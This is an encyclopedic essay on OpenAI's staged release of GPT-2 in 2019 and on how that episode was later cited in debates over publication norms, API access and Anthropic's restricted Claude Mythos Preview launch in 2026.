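# GPT-2 as a precedent for AI publication norms and model release

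## What OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that continues a piece of text. OpenAI released a small version immediately but withheld the full model because it feared that people would misuse it. It released larger versions over the next nine months, ending with the full model in November.

The episode has been a standard example ever since in arguments about how developers should release AI systems. Some people cite it in favour of publication norms, meaning shared expectations about what researchers disclose, delay or withhold when others could misuse the results. Others take it as a reason for developers to control who can use a powerful model. Critics regard it as a false alarm and conclude that developers should publish their models. In 2026, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compared the GPT-2 decision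 with the restricted launch of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

### The model and its weights

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. Training on this task alone gave the model some ability to answer questions, summarise and translate, though specialised systems still did better. GPT-2 caught people's attention because it could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of coherent prose, though not reliably. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported that the model produced reasonable samples about half the time on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, and that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

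A model of this kind consists of a program and a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights. The model predicts the next word in a text, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights slightly to make a better prediction more likely. This repeats across the whole dataset. The full GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion weights.

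Releasing a model's weights means putting them online as a file. Anyone who downloads the file can run the model on their own machines or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts to change what it writes. The developer cannot recall the file. The main alternative is access through an application programming interface (API), in which people send text to the developer's servers and receive the output. The developer then keeps the weights and can cut off a user's access.

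GPT-2 is tiny by present standards. Willison (2024) shared AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's instructions for training the smallest version from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20.

### Four releases in nine months

| 2019 | Size of model released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
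| August | 774 million | First version of a report on the release, template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Stronger detector, updated report |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and some articles still use those figures.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a report by OpenAI staff and outside researchers, is the fullest record of the episode. It presents staged release, which means releasing a model in steps with time between them to study the risks, as OpenAI's choice from the start. In its February post, however, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the term in a May update, defining it as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet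 of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) treated the May step as a change of position, which seems the better reading.

In May OpenAI judged the 355-million-parameter model much less open to misuse than the full one, and thought that many groups could already train something similar. By November other developers had released larger models than GPT-2. OpenAI still released the full model, partly to give the field a "test case" of a complete staged release.

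### The stated reasons

In its February announcement, OpenAI attributed the decision to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and described the release of the small model as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The applications it named were misleading news articles, online impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. It withheld the dataset and training code as well as the weights. OpenAI also wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

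OpenAI did not expect to keep such a model from the public for long. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but argued that withholding it would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications.

The press reduced OpenAI's position to the phrase "too dangerous to release." The Independent's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), published the day after the announcement, used the phrase in its headline but quoted OpenAI's narrower wording further down. The Next Web traced the confusion in part to an email OpenAI had sent to selected journalists before the announcement, half of it about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing such models in general. OpenAI later explained that it had been unsure whether GPT-2 was safe and was worried about text generators as a class, and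 had not meant to present GPT-2 as known to be dangerous. The headline had a basis, since OpenAI did withhold the model over possible misuse, but it presented OpenAI's uncertainty about this kind of system as a judgment that GPT-2 itself was dangerous.

OpenAI gave another account of its motives in a 2025 post, *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump, and that it had therefore treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later headed policy research at OpenAI, rejected this account. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his reply that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared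 lessons at each step, and that none of this depended on expecting a jump.

The February post supports Brundage's view, since the dangers it lists are ordinary ones like spam. But part of the purpose was rehearsal, which a person can want without believing in a sudden jump. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that a field hoping to build AGI would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

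### Four parts that can come apart

People who cite GPT-2 as a precedent often mean only part of what OpenAI did. OpenAI initially withheld the weights of its best model, released the model in stages, and shared the larger versions early with vetted partners. It also explained its decisions publicly and asked other researchers to help develop norms, a discussion it continued with the Partnership on AI, a body of companies and other organisations.

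A developer can adopt one part of OpenAI's approach to GPT-2 without the others. A company that never publishes its weights and gives no reasons has copied only the withholding, while one that publishes everything on the first day can still explain how it weighed the risks. OpenAI itself stressed the public argument in February, when it wrote that it hoped the experiment would "serve as a case study" for decisions about releasing models and code.

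### Partners and their contract

OpenAI made arrangements with four research institutions:

- Cornell University studied how readily people believe disinformation that a language model has written.
- The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use GPT-2.
- The University of Oregon worked on prompts that would reveal bias in the model's output.
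- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after someone had fine-tuned the model.

Some partners signed a contract and received the model itself. OpenAI also offered a secure interface that let partners generate text without having the weights, which was a small, early example of API access.

Solaiman and colleagues published a summary of the contract. A partner received a free, non-transferable licence for internal research, limited to the uses listed in a partner-specific exhibit. The partner could not pass the model to anyone else or use it commercially. It had to update OpenAI every four weeks and write a report at the end. It had to send OpenAI any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. It could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.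 The contract tightly limited OpenAI's liability but left the partner's unlimited.

This gave OpenAI a narrow veto over research on its own product, and the summary mentions no outside arbiter. That matters when weighing the partners' results, which were part of OpenAI's case for releasing the full model. The report includes findings only from Cornell and Middlebury.

### How convincing the text was

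Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, who ran the Cornell experiments, first tested GPT-2 with a human editor. They prompted each of the three larger models with the first one or two paragraphs of a New York Times article, generated 20 continuations per model, and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the selected texts from the 355-million model credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two largest models was around 75%, statistically similar to that for the real article.

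Kreps and McCain described one round of this work in *Not Your Father's Bots*, an article that Majalla reprinted from Foreign Affairs. Each of 500 respondents read the first two paragraphs of the Times story about the seizure of a North Korean ship, followed by either the rest of the original or one of three synthetic continuations. Between 58% and 72% of readers found the synthetic versions credible, compared with 83% for the original. The test used a single news story and synthetic texts that a person had picked, so it resembles the work of a small propaganda team with an editor and is a poor guide to mass automated spam.

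The follow-up dealt with that second weakness. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, and a script removed unwanted text such as advertisements, but nobody selected among the results. Kreps and McCain then recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each respondent read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score out of 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, though the full model produced more of the top-rated stories. Many respondents noticed errors and explained them away. None indicated that they thought the story had no human author.

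OpenAI wrote in November that these scores made it more inclined to release the full model, because the increase from the 774-million-parameter model looked small. This argument concerns only the harm that one more release would add, so it cannot show that the August release was wise. Staged release encourages this kind of reasoning because each stage becomes the baseline for judging the next.

*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), the peer-reviewed version of the work, found that people were largely unable to tell the synthetic text from human writing, but that reading it did little to change their views on policy. OpenAI made its decision before this result was published. The paper discloses that OpenAI provided early access under a non-disclosure agreement and employed Brundage.

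### Misuse and detection

The Middlebury group tested what someone could do with access to the model's weights. It collected white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writings, fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection, and generated about 50 texts from each copy with the same opening phrase. Analyses of vocabulary and topic showed that the copies quickly took on the language of their sources. Grover, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which the group had not adapted to GPT-2, also missed most of the outputs. The work established that such propaganda was feasible to produce, but did not test whether it would persuade anyone.

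OpenAI built its own detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. The test set for each model size held 5,000 passages from web pages and 5,000 that GPT-2 had generated, so guessing would score 50%. The detector identified the full model's output with about 95% accuracy, but accuracy depended heavily on the settings used to generate the text, and larger models' output was harder to detect.

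A detector with 95% accuracy would flag mostly human writing if synthetic posts were rare. Suppose that GPT-2 wrote one in every thousand posts on a website, and that the detector misclassified 5% of both synthetic and human posts. Out of 100,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 synthetic ones and wrongly flag about 5,000 that people wrote. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. It concluded that platforms would have to combine detectors with human judgement and metadata, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

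OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and organised hate. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential attackers by skill, from curious amateurs, through programmers able to build a spam tool, to states and other well-funded groups. They found forum discussions about misusing GPT-2, which they attributed to press coverage, and these had declined by mid-May. The participants showed little technical understanding, and although a few announced explicit plans, OpenAI saw no code or other sign of progress.

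Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that monitoring public forums would miss states and sophisticated criminals, who do not plan there. They added that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The public also had only the smaller models during the monitoring, so finding little misuse might mean that the threat was slight or that the available versions were too weak to be worth misusing. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", which is about as much as the monitoring could support.

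### Recommendations to the field

Solaiman and colleagues ended with three recommendations for AI practitioners, including developing frameworks for weighing the benefits of publication against its harms, which they had found hard to do before a release. They also thought researchers from other disciplines should help analyze systems that affect people outside the AI community.

They also called for infrastructure that would let outside researchers share the work of risk analysis. OpenAI had negotiated with each partner separately, which was slow. One remedy would be to vet researchers once and then give them access to many models on the same terms, as some genomics databases do. However, adding partners would increase the risk of a leak, and private sharing could put researchers who have little computing power further behind.

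The remaining recommendation was to build communication channels between AI organisations. Before the February announcement, OpenAI did not know whether other laboratories would soon publish similar models. Afterwards, it was largely unable to find out how far attempts to replicate GPT-2 had got, although it spoke with more than five groups that had succeeded. How much one laboratory achieves by holding a model back depends on what the others do, and laboratories usually keep their results private until they publish.

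## The case for shared publication norms

Some people wanted AI researchers to agree on common rules for releasing risky work, because one laboratory's restraint achieves little on its own. They valued the GPT-2 episode mainly for starting an argument about those rules, so whether GPT-2 itself was dangerous hardly mattered to them.

Rebecca Crootof made the fullest case for shared norms in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), written shortly before OpenAI released the full model. Crootof, a law professor, observed that machine learning researchers expected one another to share their advances. Few of the many ethical guidelines for AI mentioned that limited release might sometimes be right. Yet a laboratory cannot take back what it has published, so withholding work at first keeps both options open. Nobody can reliably predict how others will misuse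 a new system, and commercial and political incentives favour immediate, concrete benefits over distant risks that many people share. A team that weighs all this alone may well reach the conclusion that suits it, so Crootof wanted the field to agree on principles beforehand.

She called OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur", meaning someone who tries to persuade others to adopt a new standard of behaviour. She opposed secrecy by default because strict precaution would also delay useful technology. She suggested ten factors to weigh, including whether anyone could reverse a harm, whether its victims would find out, and what people would lose if the research stayed private.

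*GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, describes a split reaction to the model's staged release. Many machine learning researchers saw it as a bid for publicity and complained that it made OpenAI's work harder to verify. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms, even if the work was not especially risky. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release did little for GPT-2, because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a precedent for later projects. The low stakes arguably strengthen this argument, since mistakes in the procedure do less harm when the field practises on a weak model.

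A company could also use safety as an excuse for keeping valuable technology to itself, which Crootof called the pretext problem. She answered that developers can explain what a system does and why they are withholding it, and that others can criticise them if the reasons are not credible. This works only as far as outsiders can check the explanation. Outsiders could run the smaller versions of GPT-2 and, before long, build their own, but if only the developer can run a model, they have to trust the developer or testers it has chosen.

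### The dinner in March 2019

The Partnership on AI and OpenAI hosted a dinner in early March 2019 to try out the idea of reviewing research before publication. OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 inspired the event, according to Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company that had made an advance with possible malicious uses. They had to decide whether to publish the work, including a paper, code, training data and a trained model. The hypothetical cases were breakthroughs in generating video, in automatically discovering software vulnerabilities, and in conversation and reading comprehension.

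The discussion moved from whether to publish to how long to wait. If other laboratories were making similar progress, a refusal to publish might delay the technology by only a few months or years, so the panels had to ask what anyone could do to prepare in that time. Several guests doubted that a company could keep a large project secret even that long, since a leak might force it to disclose the work. Many thought it easier to change a project at the design stage than to suppress the results.

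The guests borrowed the idea of responsible disclosure from computer security, where someone who finds a bug tells the software's maker and allows time for a fix before going public. The Partnership on AI later explained that this fits AI poorly because, unlike a bug in Windows that Microsoft can fix, the human visual system can't be patched to stop fake video from fooling people. A developer could warn researchers who work on detecting fakes, but somebody would have to vet them, since anyone can claim to be one. GPT-2's synthetic text raised the same difficulty.

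After the dinner, the hosts surveyed 20 AI researchers. Some thought openness remained the best norm in almost all cases, some thought review before publication might be useful, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. The researchers did agree that if the field restricted publication at all, it should standardise the rules rather than let each organisation design its own. Leibowicz and colleagues called the sample unscientific. The agreement was also conditional, so even a researcher who opposed all restrictions could accept it.

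### Developers who followed OpenAI

OpenAI's August 2019 update, *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, listed other developers who had limited their releases. The final report by Solaiman and colleagues added Salesforce, which had published the language model CTRL in September. The evidence that OpenAI influenced these developers varies from case to case.

| Developer | What it did | Link to GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
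| Allen Institute for AI and University of Washington | Withheld the large version of Grover, which generates text as well as detecting it | Crootof reports that OpenAI's argument was part of the reason |
| Hugging Face | Limited the release of a chatbot built on GPT-2 and described how people could misuse it | OpenAI wrote that the company "explicitly adopted" a similar approach |
| AI21 Labs | Released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator | The company matched the size of the public versions of Grover and GPT-2 |
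| Salesforce | Released every version of CTRL after an outside review | The Partnership on AI supplied the reviewers |

Salesforce is an odd member of this group because it released CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, while OpenAI was still withholding the slightly smaller full GPT-2. Salesforce's researchers called CTRL the largest language model yet released to the public. *CTRL* (2019) cites historical evidence that researchers' self-imposed moratoriums are a poor way to govern technologies with many uses. The researchers asked experts at the Partnership to review the model before release and ran a scenario exercise on malicious uses. They published the model with a code of conduct that had no legal force and questions for users drawn from the Partnership's early drafts.

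Salesforce deliberated about whether to release its model, as OpenAI had, but chose not to withhold it. If GPT-2 mattered because it started a discussion, this counts as a success. It also shows how little discussion can settle, because OpenAI and Salesforce both worked with the Partnership and reached opposite decisions on models of nearly the same size.

The clearest case of influence is that of Connor Leahy, an independent researcher who replicated the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it in defiance of OpenAI. After talking with OpenAI and others, he kept it private. Crootof reports that he did so to help build norms for responsible release.

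### The Partnership's six recommendations

OpenAI and the Partnership on AI began a research collaboration on publication norms in June 2019. After a series of workshops and consultations, the Partnership published the white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It makes six recommendations about what the Partnership calls downstream consequences, meaning the later effects of research on society, including misuse and accidents.

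The Partnership wanted individual researchers to disclose more in their papers, including what the work contributes, why they did it, what its downstream consequences might be, and how much computing power it used. Authors should focus on what their own advance makes newly possible and cite other work for the rest, so that papers on face recognition don't all repeat the same warning about surveillance. A small advance needs only a short statement. Reporting the computing power used helps others reproduce the work, but it also indicates how much an attacker would need to train a similar model.

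The second recommendation is that researchers make such discussion a normal part of their work, for instance by holding seminars on a project's possible effects or seeking out colleagues in other disciplines.

Research leaders, such as managers and heads of laboratories, should review the consequences of research while a team can still change its plans. The Partnership expected that conferences would then rarely need to hold back a paper. Universities already have ethics boards, but these mostly protect experiment participants. Leaders should also commend researchers who identify negative consequences. Without that support, a researcher who raises a problem may fear losing funding, or losing credit to a rival during a long review.

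The remaining two recommendations are for conferences and journals, which have influence because researchers need publications to get jobs and grants. One is that peer reviewers should assess how well authors have considered the consequences of their work, much as they assess whether authors know the earlier literature. The other is that a separate group of experts from several disciplines should decide whether a paper is too risky to publish in full.

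The Partnership kept these judgements apart partly because they require different skills. Peer reviewers can tell whether a discussion is thorough, but estimating a harm and finding ways to reduce it takes other expertise. The other reason was that authors would be tempted to leave out the worst risks if a frank account could get their paper rejected. The Partnership therefore wanted reviewers to reward thorough discussion, and warned the experts against judging a paper solely on the dangers its authors had listed.

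Staged release appears only as an option the experts might suggest for a paper that is good enough to accept but poses a significant risk. They might also redact parts of the paper or restrict the code to vetted people. The Partnership reserved such measures for rare cases because it considered wide publication the responsible choice for most research.

The Partnership on AI gave more detail about timing on its project page. A developer can wait until defences are ready, release in stages, or hold off until an outside event such as a rival's approaching publication. It can also announce in advance a date for release or for reconsidering. OpenAI first set something like a date for reconsidering GPT-2, then turned to releasing it in stages. For researchers worried about credit, the Partnership suggested publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a paper's text. They could later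 use it to prove that they had written the paper, without revealing the contents in the meantime.

### What the recommendations could cost

The white paper discusses the drawbacks of its proposal at some length. Writing and checking the extra material takes time from researchers facing deadlines and from overloaded peer reviewers. A slow or badly explained process could become a box-ticking exercise and turn researchers against the idea. It could also create false security, because a team that wrongly believes it has covered every serious risk may be worse off than one that knows it has not looked.

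Some of the incentives could backfire too. Companies might write at length about minor problems to draw attention away from risks in their main business. Because the Partnership ties the amount of discussion to the size of the advance, researchers might understate what they have achieved.

A published list of possible misuses could also guide people who want to cause harm. OpenAI saw a milder version of this in 2019, when press coverage prompted forum discussions about misusing GPT-2. The Partnership suggested showing reviewers the full discussion of misuses and redacting it before publication. Redaction would protect the public but partly undermine the project's own aim, because other researchers cannot learn to foresee harms from discussions they never see.

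The Partnership called the recommendations a first step and expected to find out by trying them how well they worked and what they cost.

### How much came from GPT-2

The white paper describes the staged release of GPT-2 as a recent pilot in responsible publication, alongside a 2020 rule at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requiring authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact. The link from GPT-2 to the Partnership's work is well documented, since the hosts of the dinner said that GPT-2 had prompted it.

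Much of the content came from sources other than GPT-2. The Partnership traced the idea of putting impact statements into peer review to a March 2018 proposal from the Future of Computing Academy, part of the main professional society for computing, almost a year before OpenAI announced GPT-2. It also drew heavily on biosecurity and other fields with long experience of dangerous research. Leibowicz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that parts of the AI community had been debating openness for some years and that GPT-2 had accelerated the debate, which seems about right.

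NeurIPS soon found that the wording of a norm matters. Some authors understood "broader impact" in the US National Science Foundation's sense and described the benefits of their work, while others thought the conference wanted only the harms. For 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist covering negative societal impacts, research ethics and reproducibility. The checklist resembles what the Partnership recommended, but NeurIPS announced it in March 2021, six weeks before the white paper came out, so it is not an example of a conference adopting the recommendations.

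There is little evidence that anyone adopted the recommendations because the Partnership made them. Companies rarely publish the details of their internal reviews, so it is hard to tell whether research leaders changed their habits. A year later, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues wrote in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (2022) that the community "currently lacks norms on release". They found that developers took very different approaches. Meta and the volunteer group EleutherAI favoured broadly open release, OpenAI gave the public only API access, and Google and its sister laboratory DeepMind published papers about their largest models without releasing them.

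The white paper also left the question of product deployment largely unresolved. It acknowledged that AI companies often have no clear line between publishing research and launching a product, but it mainly asked them to share what they learned and test common procedures. By then OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. In 2023 the Partnership published guidance on deploying foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Its advice depends on how capable the model is and how the developer releases it.

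### Who would apply the norms

A norm against reckless publication needs somebody to decide what is reckless. The Partnership suggested that the AI field consider an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on publishing research that could help someone make a biological weapon. It was not sure whether one would work. The biosecurity board once recommended redacting some research, then reversed itself after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody learned whether the scientists would have complied. An American board would also have no counterpart in most other countries.

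Liang and colleagues at Stanford University proposed a review board that would advise developers on which outside researchers should get access to a foundation model. This was closer to the GPT-2 partnerships, though in 2019 OpenAI had chosen the researchers itself.

Under this plan, a developer would announce which models it could share, and researchers would submit a short proposal describing the type of access they needed and how they would manage the risks. At least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would assess each proposal, and the board would make a recommendation. Norms would emerge gradually from these decisions, much as case law does. Liang and colleagues cited OpenAI's GPT-2 report for the principle of staged release. They added that a developer should have to meet conditions before each wider release, such as allowing time for analysis and passing a safety standard.

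The developer could overrule the board, but it would have to do so publicly, which could embarrass it. The board would also cover only research access, so a developer could launch the same model as a product without consulting the board.

### Withheld cryptography results in 2026

The guests at the 2019 dinner imagined an AI system that could find software vulnerabilities. In December 2026, two companies faced a similar decision in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when.

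Anthropic had been more open about less dangerous results. In July 2026 it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The companies seem to limit publication when findings could threaten cryptography people already rely on.

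Neither company mentions GPT-2 in the joint statement, and the practice looks more like disclosure in computer security. Delay is clearly useful here because a remedy exists. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to these standards by the middle of 2027. In 2019, there was no comparable fix for readers who mistook synthetic text for journalism.

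Partial disclosure also caused trouble. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the statement followed a week of conflicting warnings that had rattled markets.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), supported caution about disclosure, particularly when defenders need time, but opposed slowing the research. Goldwasser argued that a pause would not prevent adversaries from making mathematical discoveries, because such discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She also attributed much of modern cryptography's strength to decades of open inquiry and independent attempts to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which cited her article, have their own interest in continuing the research.

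Her point about open inquiry is also a reason to limit how long the companies keep their methods secret, since other cryptographers cannot test work they have not seen. The joint statement gives no date for publication. Crootof and the Partnership had hoped that researchers would write shared rules for such cases, but two companies made this decision in consultation with one government.

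## The case for access controlled by the developer

A developer can control access to its model on its own, by keeping the weights and offering the model through an API, whereas shared norms only work if many developers accept them. The argument for controlling access builds on Crootof's points that nobody can reliably predict misuse and that a laboratory cannot take back what it has published. A developer that keeps the weights can admit a few users at first, watch what they do, and cut off anyone who causes harm.

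The argument assumes that nobody leaks the weights and that nobody else publishes a model about as good. It also assumes that the developer will look for misuse and act on it, even when the culprit is a paying customer.

### The GPT-3 API

OpenAI adopted this approach in June 2020, seven months after it published the full GPT-2. It offered GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger, through an API, at first only to applicants it had accepted. OpenAI (2020) gave three main reasons for not releasing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that few organisations other than large companies could have used the weights, while small businesses could afford an API. Finally, an API made it easier to respond to misuse, and OpenAI thought it "inherently safer" to start this way and broaden access over time.

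The cost of running the models is a good reason to offer an API, but OpenAI could have released the weights as well. Small businesses would have paid to use the API, while universities and large companies ran their own copies. The case for withholding the weights therefore depends on revenue and on control over misuse.

OpenAI also explained how the API fitted with what it had said about GPT-2. In 2019 it had worried mainly about malicious use such as disinformation, which is hard to prevent once anyone can download a model. With the API, it could approve each customer and each use. It had the same aim in the staged release of GPT-2, which ended with the weights being published. For GPT-3, however, "broaden access" meant admitting more customers.

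Anyone who built an application on GPT-3 had to pass an OpenAI review before launching it. OpenAI asked who the end users were, how risky the application was, and how the applicant planned to deal with misuse. It paid particular attention to how open-ended the application was, because a program that writes unlimited text from any prompt gives its users almost everything the model can do. A spammer could use such a program without dealing with OpenAI. Applicants could lower the risk by having a person check the output, limiting its length or restricting the topics. OpenAI said it would end access for uses such as harassment, spam and fake grassroots campaigns, and for applications that did too little to stop their users from causing harm.

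This gave OpenAI far better information than it had in 2019, when it looked for misuse of GPT-2 on public forums. But it also made outside researchers dependent on OpenAI's permission. Tens of thousands of people applied to its academic access programme, which began with very few researchers and prioritised work on fairness and representation. Those who wanted to study something else had to wait, whereas anyone had been able to download and examine GPT-2 since November 2019.

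### Safety and commercial interest

Withholding GPT-2 brought OpenAI publicity but no sales. With GPT-3, keeping the weights private made the business possible, so OpenAI now had both safety and commercial reasons for the same policy. Journalists noticed this immediately. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) opened by contrasting OpenAI's earlier decision to withhold its text generator for fear of misuse with its new plan to sell the technology.

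In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft, its largest investor, an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Microsoft got the underlying model, while everyone else still had to use the API. Critics, including OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, saw this as a betrayal of the openness in the company's name. The deal also suggested that a partner with enough money could get what OpenAI considered too risky to give the public.

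OpenAI's defenders can reply that licensing a model to one identifiable company, under contract, is much less risky than publishing it for everyone. OpenAI had also been open about wanting revenue, which was the first reason it gave. A commercial motive does not make a safety reason false, but it does make it weaker evidence of what drove the decision. Cases where safety costs the developer money, as when it turns down a paying customer, are stronger evidence. OpenAI's reviews could produce such cases, but outsiders would learn of them only if OpenAI or the rejected customer disclosed them.

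### A gradient of release

Developers have more options than publishing the weights or selling access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access. Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, wrote it after moving to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
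| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through a website or chat program | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Use from their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Everything, including the training data | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Staged release doesn't quite fit this scale because it describes a change over time, while the other levels describe what people can use at a given moment. Solaiman classified systems by how developers first released them and noted that GPT-2 might now count as downloadable.

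Greater openness makes it easier for outsiders to audit a system but harder for anyone to control its risks. Closing a system concentrates power in the few companies that can afford to build such systems, and they decide who may study it. Solaiman did not think one level of openness suited every model.

She also showed that outsiders can get more than a given level of access is meant to allow. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. Approved users of a downloadable model can pass it to friends. Even an API reveals something about the model behind it, and EleutherAI used its own testing software to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models OpenAI was serving.

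Developers limited access to language models more often after the staged release of GPT-2, according to Solaiman, but this does not show that GPT-2 was the cause. Models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly remained relatively open, and the larger ones tended to come from big companies, which had products to protect. According to The Decoder, staged release never caught on, and companies instead tested their models, added safeguards and shipped them. The two accounts are compatible because companies usually launched products without releasing the model weights.

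### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic held back the product too. It offered Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, only to selected organisations for defensive work, because of how good it judged the model to be at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

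The purpose was to give defenders a head start. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. Even a short delay can do lasting good, because flaws fixed during it stay fixed when attackers get a similar model.

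As part of its evidence, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while its previous model had done so twice in several hundred attempts. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. No model could complete those tasks before April 2025. However, the institute's test systems lacked many of the defences that real networks have, and Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the results to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

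Most of the flaws were harder for the public to check because 99% of them still had no fix at the time of the announcement, so Anthropic could not safely describe them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) checked one by tracing a recent repair in the OpenBSD operating system, and confirmed that the surrounding code was about 27 years old. Anthropic reported that by June, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

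### GPT-2 in the debate over Mythos

Journalists compared the decision with GPT-2 almost at once. The Economist's *Mythical monster* (2026) opens with Dario Amodei, who argued in 2019, as OpenAI's research director, that the world needed time to prepare for GPT-2. He now runs Anthropic, and The Economist suggested that he might be right this time. The Decoder argued that there was now "real evidence on the table". In May, Nature reused the phrase from the 2019 headlines in the title of a feature, *Too dangerous to release*, and asked whether Mythos had begun a "restricted-AI era".

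Critics again accused developers of seeking publicity. Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts saw limited releases mainly as a way to create hype, although most agreed that AI's hacking abilities had become dangerous. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else" and that many of his colleagues found the model about what they had expected. He still advised every defender to take it seriously.

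Willison, who did not mention GPT-2, thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build buzz, but that the caution was probably justified. This seems right, because a dramatic warning attracts attention whether or not the danger is real, so the attention is not evidence either way. Independent tests are much better evidence, and a government institute had run some in 2026 within two weeks of the start of the public argument. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) described the restriction as in many respects the responsible disclosure that security researchers had long wanted, though he had reservations about what the public had been told.

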